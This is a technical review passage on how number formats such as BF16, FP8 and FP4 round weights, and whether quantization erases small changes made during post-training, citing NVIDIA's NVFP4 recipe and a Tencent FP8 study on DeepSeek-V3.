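# Do low-precision training formats erase small behavioural changes made after pretraining?

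## Number formats, rounding and the size of post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. Pretraining, the long and expensive stage, teaches the network to predict an enormous amount of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems. It often changes each weight very little. The weight delta of a training stage is the difference between the model's weights after that stage and before it.

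A computer stores each of a model's weights in a fixed number of bits. Thirty-two bits was once the norm, but 16 replaced it for most work with language models, and 8 and 4 are now common too. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but it widens the gaps between the numbers the computer can store, and rounding can erase a change smaller than the gap. Much of the behaviour that developers care about, such as refusing a dangerous request, comes from post-training, so it matters whether changes this small survive rounding.

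### What post-training does to a weight

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with the answers they want and train it to predict those answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect post-training data, describes the purpose as teaching a model to follow instructions and respond in the desired format and style.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or a reward model prefer. Each example holds a question, a preferred answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and showed that preference tuning could use a simple loss function without reinforcement learning.

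In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a model trained to predict human preferences or from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) covers reinforcement learning with program-based rewards.

All of these methods change the weights through an optimizer, which uses an error signal to adjust every weight slightly. The optimizer is usually Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient (how the error would respond to a change in that weight) and a running average v of the gradient's square. It then moves the weight by η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate. The ratio m/√v is close to 1 if the gradient keeps the same sign and size from step to step, and falls toward 0 if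 the gradient fluctuates. The learning rate is therefore a rough ceiling on the step size. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, gives the strict ceiling as 1.165 learning rates for one common setting of Adam's constants and 7.3 for another, and finds that most steps are much smaller than one learning rate.

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives about 0.000001 as the common learning rate for reinforcement learning on language models, and most of its runs last 150 steps. A weight of 0.02 that moved by 0.000001 in the same direction at every step would change by 0.00015 over 150 steps, or 0.75% of its value. Many real weights move less because their gradients keep changing sign, and measured changes vary considerably with the method and the learning rate.

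### How a format stores a number

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set a power of two, and the mantissa bits set a position between that power and the next. For example, 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so the exponent is −6 and the mantissa has to record the 0.28.

With M mantissa bits, a format divides the stretch between one power of two and the next into 2ᴹ equal parts. The values it can represent form its grid, and the gap between two neighbouring values is a cell. For a number whose exponent is E, the cell has width

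s = 2ᴱ⁻ᴹ.

Cells double in width at each successive power of two, so large weights sit in wider cells than small weights. Whether a change registers therefore depends on its size relative to the weight.

The 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Its cell at 0.02 is about two billionths wide, more than five hundred times smaller than the example's step, so every step registers. Two 16-bit formats split their bits differently. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. As Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out, the next number after 1 is about 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16. What BF16 offers in return is the range of FP32, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas FP16 stops near 65,000 and needs extra machinery to keep small gradients from turning into zero. BF16 became the standard for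 training language models for that reason. Its cell at 0.02 is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122. (The BF16 value closest to 0.02 is really 0.02002, near enough to go on calling it 0.02.)

### Eight bits and four

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of FP8. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and represents values up to 448. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, and represents values up to 57,344. The paper recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes as it runs) and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range.

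8-bit formats cover a narrow range, so before converting a tensor (an array of weights or other values), software multiplies it by a scale factor that brings its largest entry near the top of the format's range. It divides the factor out again afterwards. A scale that is a power of two only shifts the exponent, so the E4M3 cell around 0.02 is 2⁻⁹ (about 0.00195) wide, sixteen times as wide as in BF16. Other scales move the grid values, and the cell at 0.02 can then be from 0.00125 to 0.0025 wide.

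With 4 bits there is hardly a grid left. The FP4 element format, E2M1, has one mantissa bit and can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. One scale for a whole tensor would push too many weights to zero, so small blocks of weights each get their own. In MXFP4, which Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, tested along with its 6-bit and 8-bit relatives, 32 neighbouring values share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 is the chip maker NVIDIA's variant. According to NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, its blocks hold 16 values, the block scale is itself an E4M3 number, and a further FP32 scale covers the whole tensor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, write the result as

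x̂ = S · s_b · Q(x / (S · s_b)),

where S is the tensor's scale, s_b the block's scale and Q rounding to the eight magnitudes above. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 costs 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 4.5, by the reckoning of *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats.

The finer scale can reduce rounding error. Suppose the largest weight in the block is 0.06 and another is 0.02. NVFP4 can set the combined scale very close to 0.01, so 0.06 becomes the code 6 and 0.02 becomes the code 2. The conversion procedure that Rouhani and colleagues used for MXFP4 would choose a scale of 2⁻⁷, about 0.0078. Dividing 0.02 by that scale gives 2.56, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 0.0234. The 0.06 exceeds the range and decodes as 0.047. Since the scale depends on the largest weight in the block, training that moves that weight far enough will also change the values that the other weights can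 take. The example below holds the scale fixed.

### Rounding and the half-cell threshold

Round-to-nearest, the usual rule in hardware, replaces a number with the closest value the format can represent. If the number is exactly halfway between two such values, a fixed rule breaks the tie, usually by choosing the one whose last bit is zero.

Suppose a weight starts exactly on a grid value q, with neighbouring grid values a distance s away on each side, and training moves it by d. The rounded value changes only at the halfway points, q − s/2 and q + s/2, so if |d| is less than s/2, rounding returns the weight to q and erases the change. Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stated the same condition for a single optimizer step in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*. For BF16, the threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on where the weight falls between two powers of two. Gao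 and Gao use the round figure of 1/256, while Singh gives both ends of the range. Singh also gives the example of an update of 0.00001, which cannot change any BF16 weight larger than about 0.004. For E4M3, the threshold is much higher, between 1/32 and 1/16 of the weight.

What happens over many steps depends on where the moves add up. Suppose a precise copy of the weight collects them and the computer rounds only a second copy. With a constant step δ, the rounded value changes once nδ exceeds s/2, that is, after about n = s/(2δ) steps. For the weight of 0.02, placed on the nearest grid value in each format, this gives:

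| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Cell around 0.02 | Steps of 0.000001 until the rounded value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 0.0000000019 | 1 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 0.000015 | 8 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | 0.000122 | about 61 |
| FP8 E4M3, power-of-two scale | 4 and 3 | 0.00195 | about 980 |
| FP8 E5M2, power-of-two scale | 5 and 2 | 0.0039 | about 1,950 |
| FP4, block scale 0.01 | 2 and 1 | 0.005 below, 0.01 above | about 2,500 downward, 5,000 upward |

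The FP4 row has two answers because the neighbours of code 2 are 1.5 and 3, so the halfway points are 1.75 and 2.5.

Without a precise copy, the computer rounds the weight itself after every step. The first step takes it to 0.020001, rounding takes it back to 0.02, and the second step starts from 0.02 again. In BF16 this weight will never move, even over 61,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate, the usual fix for unstable training, makes the problem worse.

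A run of 150 steps moves the accumulated weight past the BF16 threshold, but only about 15 percent of the way to the E4M3 threshold and 6 percent of the way to the nearer FP4 threshold. This assumes that every step moves the weight in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, reaching the BF16 threshold would take about 3,700 (61²) steps on average, instead of 61. Rounding can also enlarge a change, because the BF16 value moves by a whole cell when it does change, so a true move of 0.000062 becomes one of 0.000122.

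A small update is more likely to survive rounding in two cases. The first is when the weight itself is small, because BF16 values are closer together near zero. A BF16 weight of 0.0002, for example, changes after a single step of 0.000001. The second is when the weight starts between two BF16 values, since a tiny change may then be enough to make it round differently. The calculation assumes that weights start exactly on BF16 values, which is true when a trainer loads a published BF16 model and later rounds it to BF16 again.

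Stochastic rounding is the main alternative to round-to-nearest. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the true value. A number that lies a quarter of the way up its cell goes to the upper neighbour one time in four. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, illustrate it with π. Rounded to 3.142 over and over and summed, π gains an error of about 0.00041 with every addition, always in the same direction. Stochastic rounding picks 3.142 about 59 percent of the time and 3.141 otherwise, and the errors largely cancel. The rules are close relatives in their arithmetic. In the notation of Wang and Wang (2026), in *Draw Once*, a master value m becomes

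q = s · ⌊m/s + u⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Round-to-nearest sets u to one half (exact ties aside), and stochastic rounding draws u afresh between 0 and 1.

One step moves the example weight by 0.8 percent of a BF16 cell, which agrees with Wang and Wang's estimate of about a hundredth of a cell for a typical step at this learning rate. Stochastic rounding therefore has a 0.8 percent chance of moving the stored value up to the next one. Any single weight will probably stay the same, but about 8,200 in a million such weights will move, and the average change will be correct. This adds noise, because each move is about 122 times as large as the intended step. Recent AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Google support stochastic rounding in hardware.

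### Where precision falls

"Trained in FP8" and "a 4-bit model" can each describe quite different setups, because precision can drop at four places. A small change is more likely to be lost at some of these places than at others.

One use of low-precision formats is to speed up the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in training a network. Developers round the inputs of each multiplication to FP8 or FP4, which makes the computed gradients less exact but does not necessarily erase changes the optimizer has already accumulated. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model with most of its multiplications in FP4 but kept the optimizer's own weights in FP32.

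In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) proposed accumulating the optimizer's updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights, called master weights, while the rest of training runs in 16 bits. At each step, the computer rounds a temporary copy of the master weights for the multiplications, then applies the update to the master weights. The team tested this on a speech recognition model trained on about 800 hours of Mandarin. With 32-bit master weights, the results matched full 32-bit training, but with updates written directly to FP16 weights, the model lost 80 percent of its accuracy in relative terms. Zamirai and colleagues later isolated the cause in BF16. When they stored the weights in 32 bits and kept 16 bits and round-to-nearest everywhere else, accuracy returned to the 32-bit level. Stochastic rounding of the weight updates, without a 32-bit copy, did as well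 as 32-bit training in five of their seven applications. Master weights are the standard protection against losing updates smaller than half the gap between adjacent 16-bit values, though some training recipes leave them out to save memory.

Reinforcement learning adds a third place where rounding occurs. The model has to generate a lot of text during training, usually through a separate fast-generation engine with its own rounded copy of the weights. Gao and Gao examined six open-source training frameworks and found that all of them produce this served copy from the master weights by round-to-nearest. The master weights may therefore keep small updates while the model learns from text generated by weights that have not yet changed. In the example, a BF16 served copy stays at 0.02 for the first 61 steps.

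The last copy of the model is the one released to users, which developers often shrink by rounding it to fewer bits without further training. This is confusingly called post-training quantization, where "post-training" means after all training has ended, including preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The loss in general ability can be small. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 16 bits to E4M3, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.19 to 10.29. But perplexity averaged over ordinary text is a poor guide to whether small changes made after pretraining survive, because it might barely change if the model lost a habit that appears only on a few kinds of prompt.

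Quantization-aware training prepares a model for such rounding. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward pass, in which the network computes its output, that uses rounded weights while the optimizer updates full-precision master copies. Because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, its gradient is almost always zero, and the ordinary calculation would leave the weights unchanged. The common remedy, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. Training then measures the rounded model's error and keeps adjusting the master weights as long as that error persists. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) distinguishes this method from native low-precision training, which also rounds the gradients for speed. Quantization-aware training keeps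 gradients in high precision because its purpose is to produce an accurate small model.

Researchers and engineers have reached three conclusions about how this rounding affects behaviour. Some hold that it cancels the small changes made in post-training and moves a model back toward its earlier behaviour. Others hold that the changes survive, because high-precision master copies of the weights accumulate them until enough of the rounded weights change too. Others find that behaviour does shift, but in directions that nobody can predict from the size of the changes or the number of bits.

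## What FP8 and FP4 training rounds and what it leaves in high precision

Which of these conclusions holds depends partly on which numbers a training run rounds. NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe, the best-documented case, rounds the inputs to most of the large matrix multiplications but leaves the optimizer's master weights in high precision.

### From 16 bits to 8 and 4

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA's GB200 chip multiplies matrices four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and twice as fast as in FP8. On the GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16 and three times as fast as FP8. Whole training runs gain less, because the chip also has to compute scales, pack the rounded values and do all the work outside the multiplications. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 18,800 tokens (word fragments) per second on each chip for an 8-billion-parameter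 model in BF16. NVIDIA's NVFP4 software reached 27,600, and Hu's fastest custom code reached 37,900.

*FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from BF16, the dominant pretraining format until recently, to FP8. One team trained in FP8 on up to 100 billion tokens. Another went to 2 trillion, where training became unstable until the team modified the network's activation function. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model in FP8, using finer-grained scales to keep training stable. NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe, published in September 2025, describes FP8 training as widely adopted.

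### Three multiplications per layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an input matrix X by a weight matrix W. Training such a layer takes three multiplications:

Y = X Wᵀ (the forward pass, which computes the layer's output)

dX = dY W (the gradient that goes back to the layer before)

dW = dYᵀ X (the gradient for the weights)

Here dY is the gradient from the next layer, which measures how the error changes with this layer's output. Each of the three multiplications has two inputs, and NVIDIA's recipe rounds all six inputs to NVFP4. The chip adds up the products in higher precision and returns the results in BF16 or FP32.

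Of the three results, only dW goes to the optimizer, and NVIDIA keeps it in FP32. The master weights and Adam's two running averages are also in FP32, so small updates still change them.

NVIDIA also keeps the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, the normalization layers and the core of the attention mechanism in BF16 or FP32. It exempts some linear layers from FP4 too, because training diverged when all of them ran in FP4. The last layers are the most sensitive. In a 1.2-billion-parameter test model, training was stable when the first two and last two blocks were in BF16, but not when only the first four were. For its 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA cautiously kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, which contain 16 percent of the linear layers.

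### Block scales and the Hadamard transform

In NVFP4, 16 neighbouring values share a scale. The forward pass would group weights along the rows of W and the backward pass along its columns, so the same weight could round to two different values. The backward pass would then compute the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the forward pass used. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 tile of weights a single scale. Activations and gradients still use blocks of 16 values.

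Outliers are a separate problem. One very large value forces a large scale on its block, and its small neighbours round to zero. The remedy is a Hadamard transform, which multiplies the block by a matrix H whose entries are all +1 or −1 apart from a common factor. Each new value is then a sum or difference of all the old ones. With four values and a factor of one half, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. Since H is orthogonal,

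(A H)(Hᵀ B) = A B,

so transforming both inputs leaves the exact product unchanged. Only the rounding error differs.

The transform can also combine evenly spread values into one large value, as when it turns 4, 4, 4, 4 into 8, 0, 0, 0. NVIDIA makes this less likely by first flipping the signs of some entries in a random pattern. It applies the transform only to the inputs of the dW multiplication. Transforming the weights would again produce two rounded versions of them, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, transforming the inputs of either of the other multiplications made the loss worse.

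### Random rounding for gradients, nearest rounding for the rest

NVIDIA rounds gradients stochastically, and weights and activations to the nearest value. The smallest positive FP4 value is 0.5 (in units of the block's scale), so round-to-nearest turns everything below 0.25 into zero. A gradient entry of 0.1 would always become zero. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into zero otherwise, so its average is still 0.1. Each entry of dW is a sum over all the tokens in a batch, and Adam then averages over steps, so these random errors largely cancel.

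Rounding errors do not average out this way in the forward pass, because every token in the batch uses the same rounded weights. The size of the error from a single rounding is what matters there, and stochastic rounding makes it larger on average. If a value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two adjacent representable values a distance s apart, the mean squared error is s²/12 for round-to-nearest and s²/6 for stochastic rounding.

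NVIDIA tested stochastic rounding on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, using a trillion training tokens and keeping every linear layer in NVFP4 except those in the last four blocks. Training converged when NVIDIA applied stochastic rounding to the gradients, but diverged when it was applied to the weights or activations instead. The 12-billion-parameter model needed stochastic rounding of the gradients in both backward multiplications.

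Zamirai and colleagues found earlier that stochastic rounding can replace a 32-bit copy of the weights, but they applied it to the stored weights, where small updates have to add up over many steps. NVIDIA applied it to the temporary copy of the weights that a multiplication uses once and discards, so the two results don't conflict.

Other teams applied stochastic rounding to different inputs. Chmiel and colleagues tried it on each of the six inputs in turn in a 350-million-parameter model. It helped for dY in both backward multiplications and for X in the dW multiplication, and hurt everywhere else. The mathematical argument for including X is that if dY and X are rounded stochastically and independently, the average of the rounded product is exactly dYᵀX, whereas rounding X to nearest leaves its rounding error in the average. But NVIDIA saw little benefit from stochastically rounding anything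 beyond the gradients, and Hu trained successfully with stochastic rounding in the dX multiplication alone.

The right rounding rule also depends on the format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares NVFP4 and MXFP4 with a 4-bit format from Huawei that has two mantissa bits instead of one. On a 1-billion-parameter model, stochastic rounding of the gradients narrowed NVFP4's loss gap to BF16 from 1.42 to 1.27 percent. With the Huawei format it widened the gap, by 4.56 percentage points when used on its own. The paper's explanation is that the finer format already preserves the small values that stochastic rounding is meant to preserve, so stochastic rounding only adds noise.

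### How close FP4 comes to higher precision

In its main test, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version of the same model. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which need less computation than attention to process long texts. The FP8 version used E4M3 for all linear layers except those in the first block and the last two blocks.

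The NVFP4 model's validation loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run. Over the last fifth of training, as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate, the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent. Benchmark scores were close. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the FP8 model, and 76.57 against 77.36 on the older MMLU. It did better on grade-school mathematics (92.27 against 89.08) and worse on code (56.67 against 59.52), which NVIDIA suspects is partly noise in the evaluation. NVIDIA ran these evaluations in BF16, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would do with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

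NVIDIA switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, which closed the gap to FP8. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, so most of it came from rounding the weights and activations rather than from noisy gradients.

Chmiel and colleagues instead attributed the lost accuracy to the backward pass. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, using 256 Intel Gaudi2 accelerators. Those chips have no FP4 circuits, so the team simulated the rounding, which shows the effect on accuracy but not on speed. The model averaged 57.41 percent on six benchmarks, against 57.90 for BF16. They then trained it on another 20 billion tokens with the forward pass still in FP4 and both backward multiplications in BF16. The average rose to 58.78, against 58.01 for a BF16 model with the same extra training.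 NVIDIA also tried raising precision in the backward pass alone but saw no such recovery. The two experiments do not necessarily contradict each other, because the models differ in size, architecture and training length, and Chmiel and colleagues also restarted the learning rate for the extra phase.

The most careful comparison of recipes so far is *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, in which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put the competing techniques into one software stack and trained two models on up to a trillion tokens. They replaced stochastic rounding of the gradients with MS-EDEN, which rotates each block at random and then corrects its scale. Both methods are right on average, but MS-EDEN's errors are smaller. They also allowed two possible scales for each block and applied larger Hadamard transforms to both backward multiplications. Together, these changes narrowed the loss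 gap to BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on the other, while repeated runs of one recipe differed by at most about 0.06 percent.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Final loss above the baseline with NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% (MXFP4: about 2.5%) |
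| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Hu | 8 billion | up to 160 billion | BF16 | 1.34%, or 0.87% with the last four blocks in BF16 |
| Taghian and colleagues | 8 billion | 50 billion | BF16 | 0.99% |

The shorter runs deserve less weight because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weak recipes often looked better at first. Their 8-billion-parameter model diverged when they put every layer in FP4, but only after 300 billion tokens. Taghian and colleagues ran nearly all linear layers in FP4, and training stayed stable with NVFP4's full scaling, but they stopped at 50 billion tokens. All of these studies measured loss or benchmark accuracy on pretrained models, so they offer no direct evidence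 about refusals or other behaviours learned in preference tuning.

### Which released models use these formats

NVIDIA has used its recipe for two large open mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. The attention projections, the embeddings and the final 15 percent of the network stayed in BF16. The smaller Nemotron 3 Nano was still a BF16 model.

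*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. A full BF16 run would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took checkpoints from the NVFP4 run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 run's training loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the BF16 branches. This is a weaker test than a separate BF16 run because each branch started from weights that FP4 training had produced.

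| Model | Parameters | Format before post-training | Release formats after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | NVFP4 | BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | NVFP4 | BF16 and NVFP4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | continues from Nemotron 3 Super | BF16 and NVFP4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | FP8, mixed with other formats | FP4 for the experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere |
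| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | FP8, mixed with other formats | FP4 for the experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere |

NVIDIA released the base versions of Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in BF16, and it produced Super's final base model by averaging a series of late checkpoints. So pretraining in NVFP4 does not leave a model's weights limited to the values FP4 can represent. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor that starts from Nemotron 3 Super and is trained further before NVIDIA rounds a copy to NVFP4.

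The DeepSeek entries come from the model card, which lists the format of each released file but does not prove that every training step used that format. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the training framework builds on that of V3, which was trained in FP8, and DeepSeek introduced FP4 during post-training through quantization-aware training. The report also describes how machines stochastically round gradients for the expert layers to BF16, a 16-bit format, to halve the traffic when exchanging them, and then add them up in FP32.

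These are all open-weight models from two developers. Their documentation does not show which formats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use for their closed models, so we cannot assume that FP4 pretraining is already the norm for frontier models.

### What this does to a small update

With master weights in FP32, low-precision multiplication makes each update noisier but does not round it away. Suppose a weight's true gradient is g and rounding adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, n steps move the weight by nηg on average, while the noise contributes about ησ√n, so the intended movement grows faster than the noise. Even if σ is ten times g, the intended movement after 150 steps is about 1.2 times the typical noise. In the earlier example, by contrast, the BF16 weight without a master copy never moves.

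Adam divides the update by √v, and v includes the variance of the noise, so in the same example the average step would be only about a tenth as long. The change would accumulate more slowly, but FP32 is still precise enough to record it.

Chmiel and colleagues worked out when the noise becomes a serious problem. For a step against a noisy gradient, the expected change in the loss is

E[ΔL] = −η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + σ² tr H),

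where g is now the gradient of all the weights together and H describes the curvature of the loss. The first term is progress. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise increases it. After some simplifying assumptions, they conclude that training stops being effective once the typical gradient per weight falls below √3 times σ. In a 60-million-parameter model, switching to more precise gradients closed the loss gap to the full-precision baseline.

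Their formula implies a milder effect than that conclusion suggests. If the learning rate adapts to the noise, expected progress at the threshold is still three quarters of its noise-free value. The threshold is where a little more noise reduces that progress the most. With a fixed learning rate, however, the noise term can outweigh the progress. Gradients in preference tuning could well be small enough for this to matter, but the team tested only pretraining, and Agrusa and colleagues list post-training among the topics they did not cover.

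Some gradients vanish altogether. While training *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA found that a growing number of weight gradients were exactly zero, reaching 7 percent of all parameters by the end. In a matched test on the smaller Nano architecture, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and the number returned to normal after a switch to BF16. The cause was underflow. In some tiles that mixed large and tiny weights, the tiny ones rounded to zero, which zeroed the gradients that depended on them. FP32 master weights cannot prevent this, because the information is lost before it reaches them. This probably matters little here, because many of the corresponding BF16 gradients were below 10⁻¹², and Adam normally adds a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to √v, so they would hardly have moved the weights anyway.

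Rounding in the forward pass can delay the effect of an update. The network computes its output from the FP4 copy of the weights, so a change in a master weight has no effect until it moves that copy to the next FP4 value. The weight of 0.02 in the earlier example starts exactly on an FP4 value, so this takes at least 2,500 steps in one direction. A master weight already close to a rounding boundary can cross it in a single step. Until the copy changes, the optimizer keeps receiving gradients for the old rounded weight. This may partly explain why the FP4 loss gap widens late in training, as both NVIDIA and Agrusa and colleagues observed. As the learning rate falls, the remaining improvements require finer and finer adjustments, and the FP4 copy can represent only some of them. NVIDIA's finding that a more precise forward pass recovers most of the loss is consistent with this explanation,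 though neither team tested it directly.

Post-training makes even smaller updates to the weights. The learning rate in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run was 0.00045 for most of training and ended at 0.0000045, whereas 0.000001 is common in reinforcement learning. FP32 master weights can hold steps of that size, but not every optimizer keeps them. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends quantization to the optimizer, and some recipes for preference tuning drop the 32-bit copy. If those recipes round the stored weights to nearest, each step must again exceed half the gap between adjacent representable values to change a weight.

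## The case that rounding returns a model toward its base

FP32 master weights can hold every small update, but users often get a rounded copy, and some argue that rounding undoes post-training in that copy. They expect the copy to lose much of its post-training, so that its behaviour moves back toward what it was before. They also expect it to remain fluent and knowledgeable, because general ability does not depend on differences between weights that are small enough for rounding to remove.

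### Why the smallest rounding error can erase a change

Yu, Tang and colleagues at Tencent make this argument most explicitly in *DAQ* (2026). Their example is a weight of 5.0 that fine-tuning moves to 5.3. Rounding it to the nearest whole number gives 5, with a squared error of 0.09. Keeping any trace of the change would mean rounding up to 6, with a squared error of 0.49. A method that minimizes the error will therefore choose 5 and erase the change. The team describes rounding as a form of regularization, which smooths away fine detail in a model. Regularization can be useful during training, but here the fine detail is what post-training added.

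The mathematical part of the argument concerns mean squared error, which many rounding methods try to minimize. Call the weights before tuning W_base, the tuned weights W_post and the rounded weights Q(W_post). A developer who cares about the weight delta might try to make the delta after rounding as close as possible to the delta before it. But

‖(Q(W_post) − W_base) − (W_post − W_base)‖² = ‖Q(W_post) − W_post‖².

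The base weights cancel, so minimizing the squared error of the delta is the same as minimizing the ordinary rounding error. Both penalize an error that reverses a change the same as an equally large error that exaggerates it. If the weight of 5.3 were rounded to 4.9 or 5.7, the error would be 0.4 either way, although 4.9 reverses the change from the original 5.0 and 5.7 more than doubles it.

Yu and colleagues propose two measures that do depend on the base. One is the share of weights whose change keeps its sign after rounding. The other is the cosine similarity between the deltas before and after rounding, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

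However, the identity shows only that squared error ignores the base, while the argument depends on squared error favouring it. In the example, the weight returns to 5.0 because 5.0 is a grid value. A weight that tuning moved from 5.3 to 5.6 would round to 5 before tuning and to 6 after it, so rounding would enlarge the change.

### An FP8 test on DeepSeek-V3

The Tencent team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a toy dataset of dialogues written in a distinctive style. It then graded the model from 0 to 2 on how well it kept to the style, and separately on general abilities such as answering accurately and respecting word limits. To make the standard FP8 versions, the team rounded the weights to E4M3, using a scale that mapped the largest weight to the top of the format's range. One version used a separate scale for each block of weights, and the other used one for each channel (a row or column of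 a weight matrix).

The team also searched for better scales. For each weight matrix, it tried about 15 multiples of the standard scale and kept the one that did best on either squared error or one of the two new measures. It ran each search over three ranges of multiples. The table shows the worst style score from the squared-error searches and the best style score from the searches that preserved signs.

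| Version | Distance from the tuned weights | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, BF16 | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Tuned model, BF16 | 0 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Standard FP8, block scales | 48,641 | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Standard FP8, channel scales | 51,790 | 1.323 | 1.501 |
| Least squared error, block scales | 28,634 | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Least squared error, channel scales | 33,460 | 0.440 | 1.493 |
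| Most signs preserved, block scales | 66,939 | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| Most signs preserved, channel scales | 66,691 | 1.761 | 1.438 |

With block scales, standard rounding removed 42 percent of the style that tuning had added, and with channel scales it removed 26 percent. General ability barely changed. SmoothQuant and AWQ, two established methods that rescale weights based on activations, scored 1.378 and 1.399 on style, only slightly better than standard rounding.

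A rounded model can be numerically closer to the tuned model and still behave less like it. In the experiment's searches, choosing scales by squared error brought the weights closer to the tuned weights than standard rounding did, but removed up to 97 percent of the added style. Choosing them by sign restored the style completely, even though the weights ended up further away. The cosine searches did nearly as well, with a best score of 1.726.

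The two proposed measures, sign preservation and cosine similarity, do not fully explain the results. Standard rounding with block scales preserved 54.5 percent of the signs and scored 1.081 on style. One squared-error search with channel scales preserved 58.4 percent but scored only 0.569. Their cosine similarities were almost the same, at 0.239 and 0.236.

Yu and colleagues call the study a pilot. It covers one model, one small dataset and one number format, and reports no margins of error in its tables, so the difference between 1.709 and 1.761 may be due to chance. DeepSeek had released V3 in FP8, so the base weights may have started on or near the values that rounding returned them to.

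### Forgotten text that comes back at 4 bits

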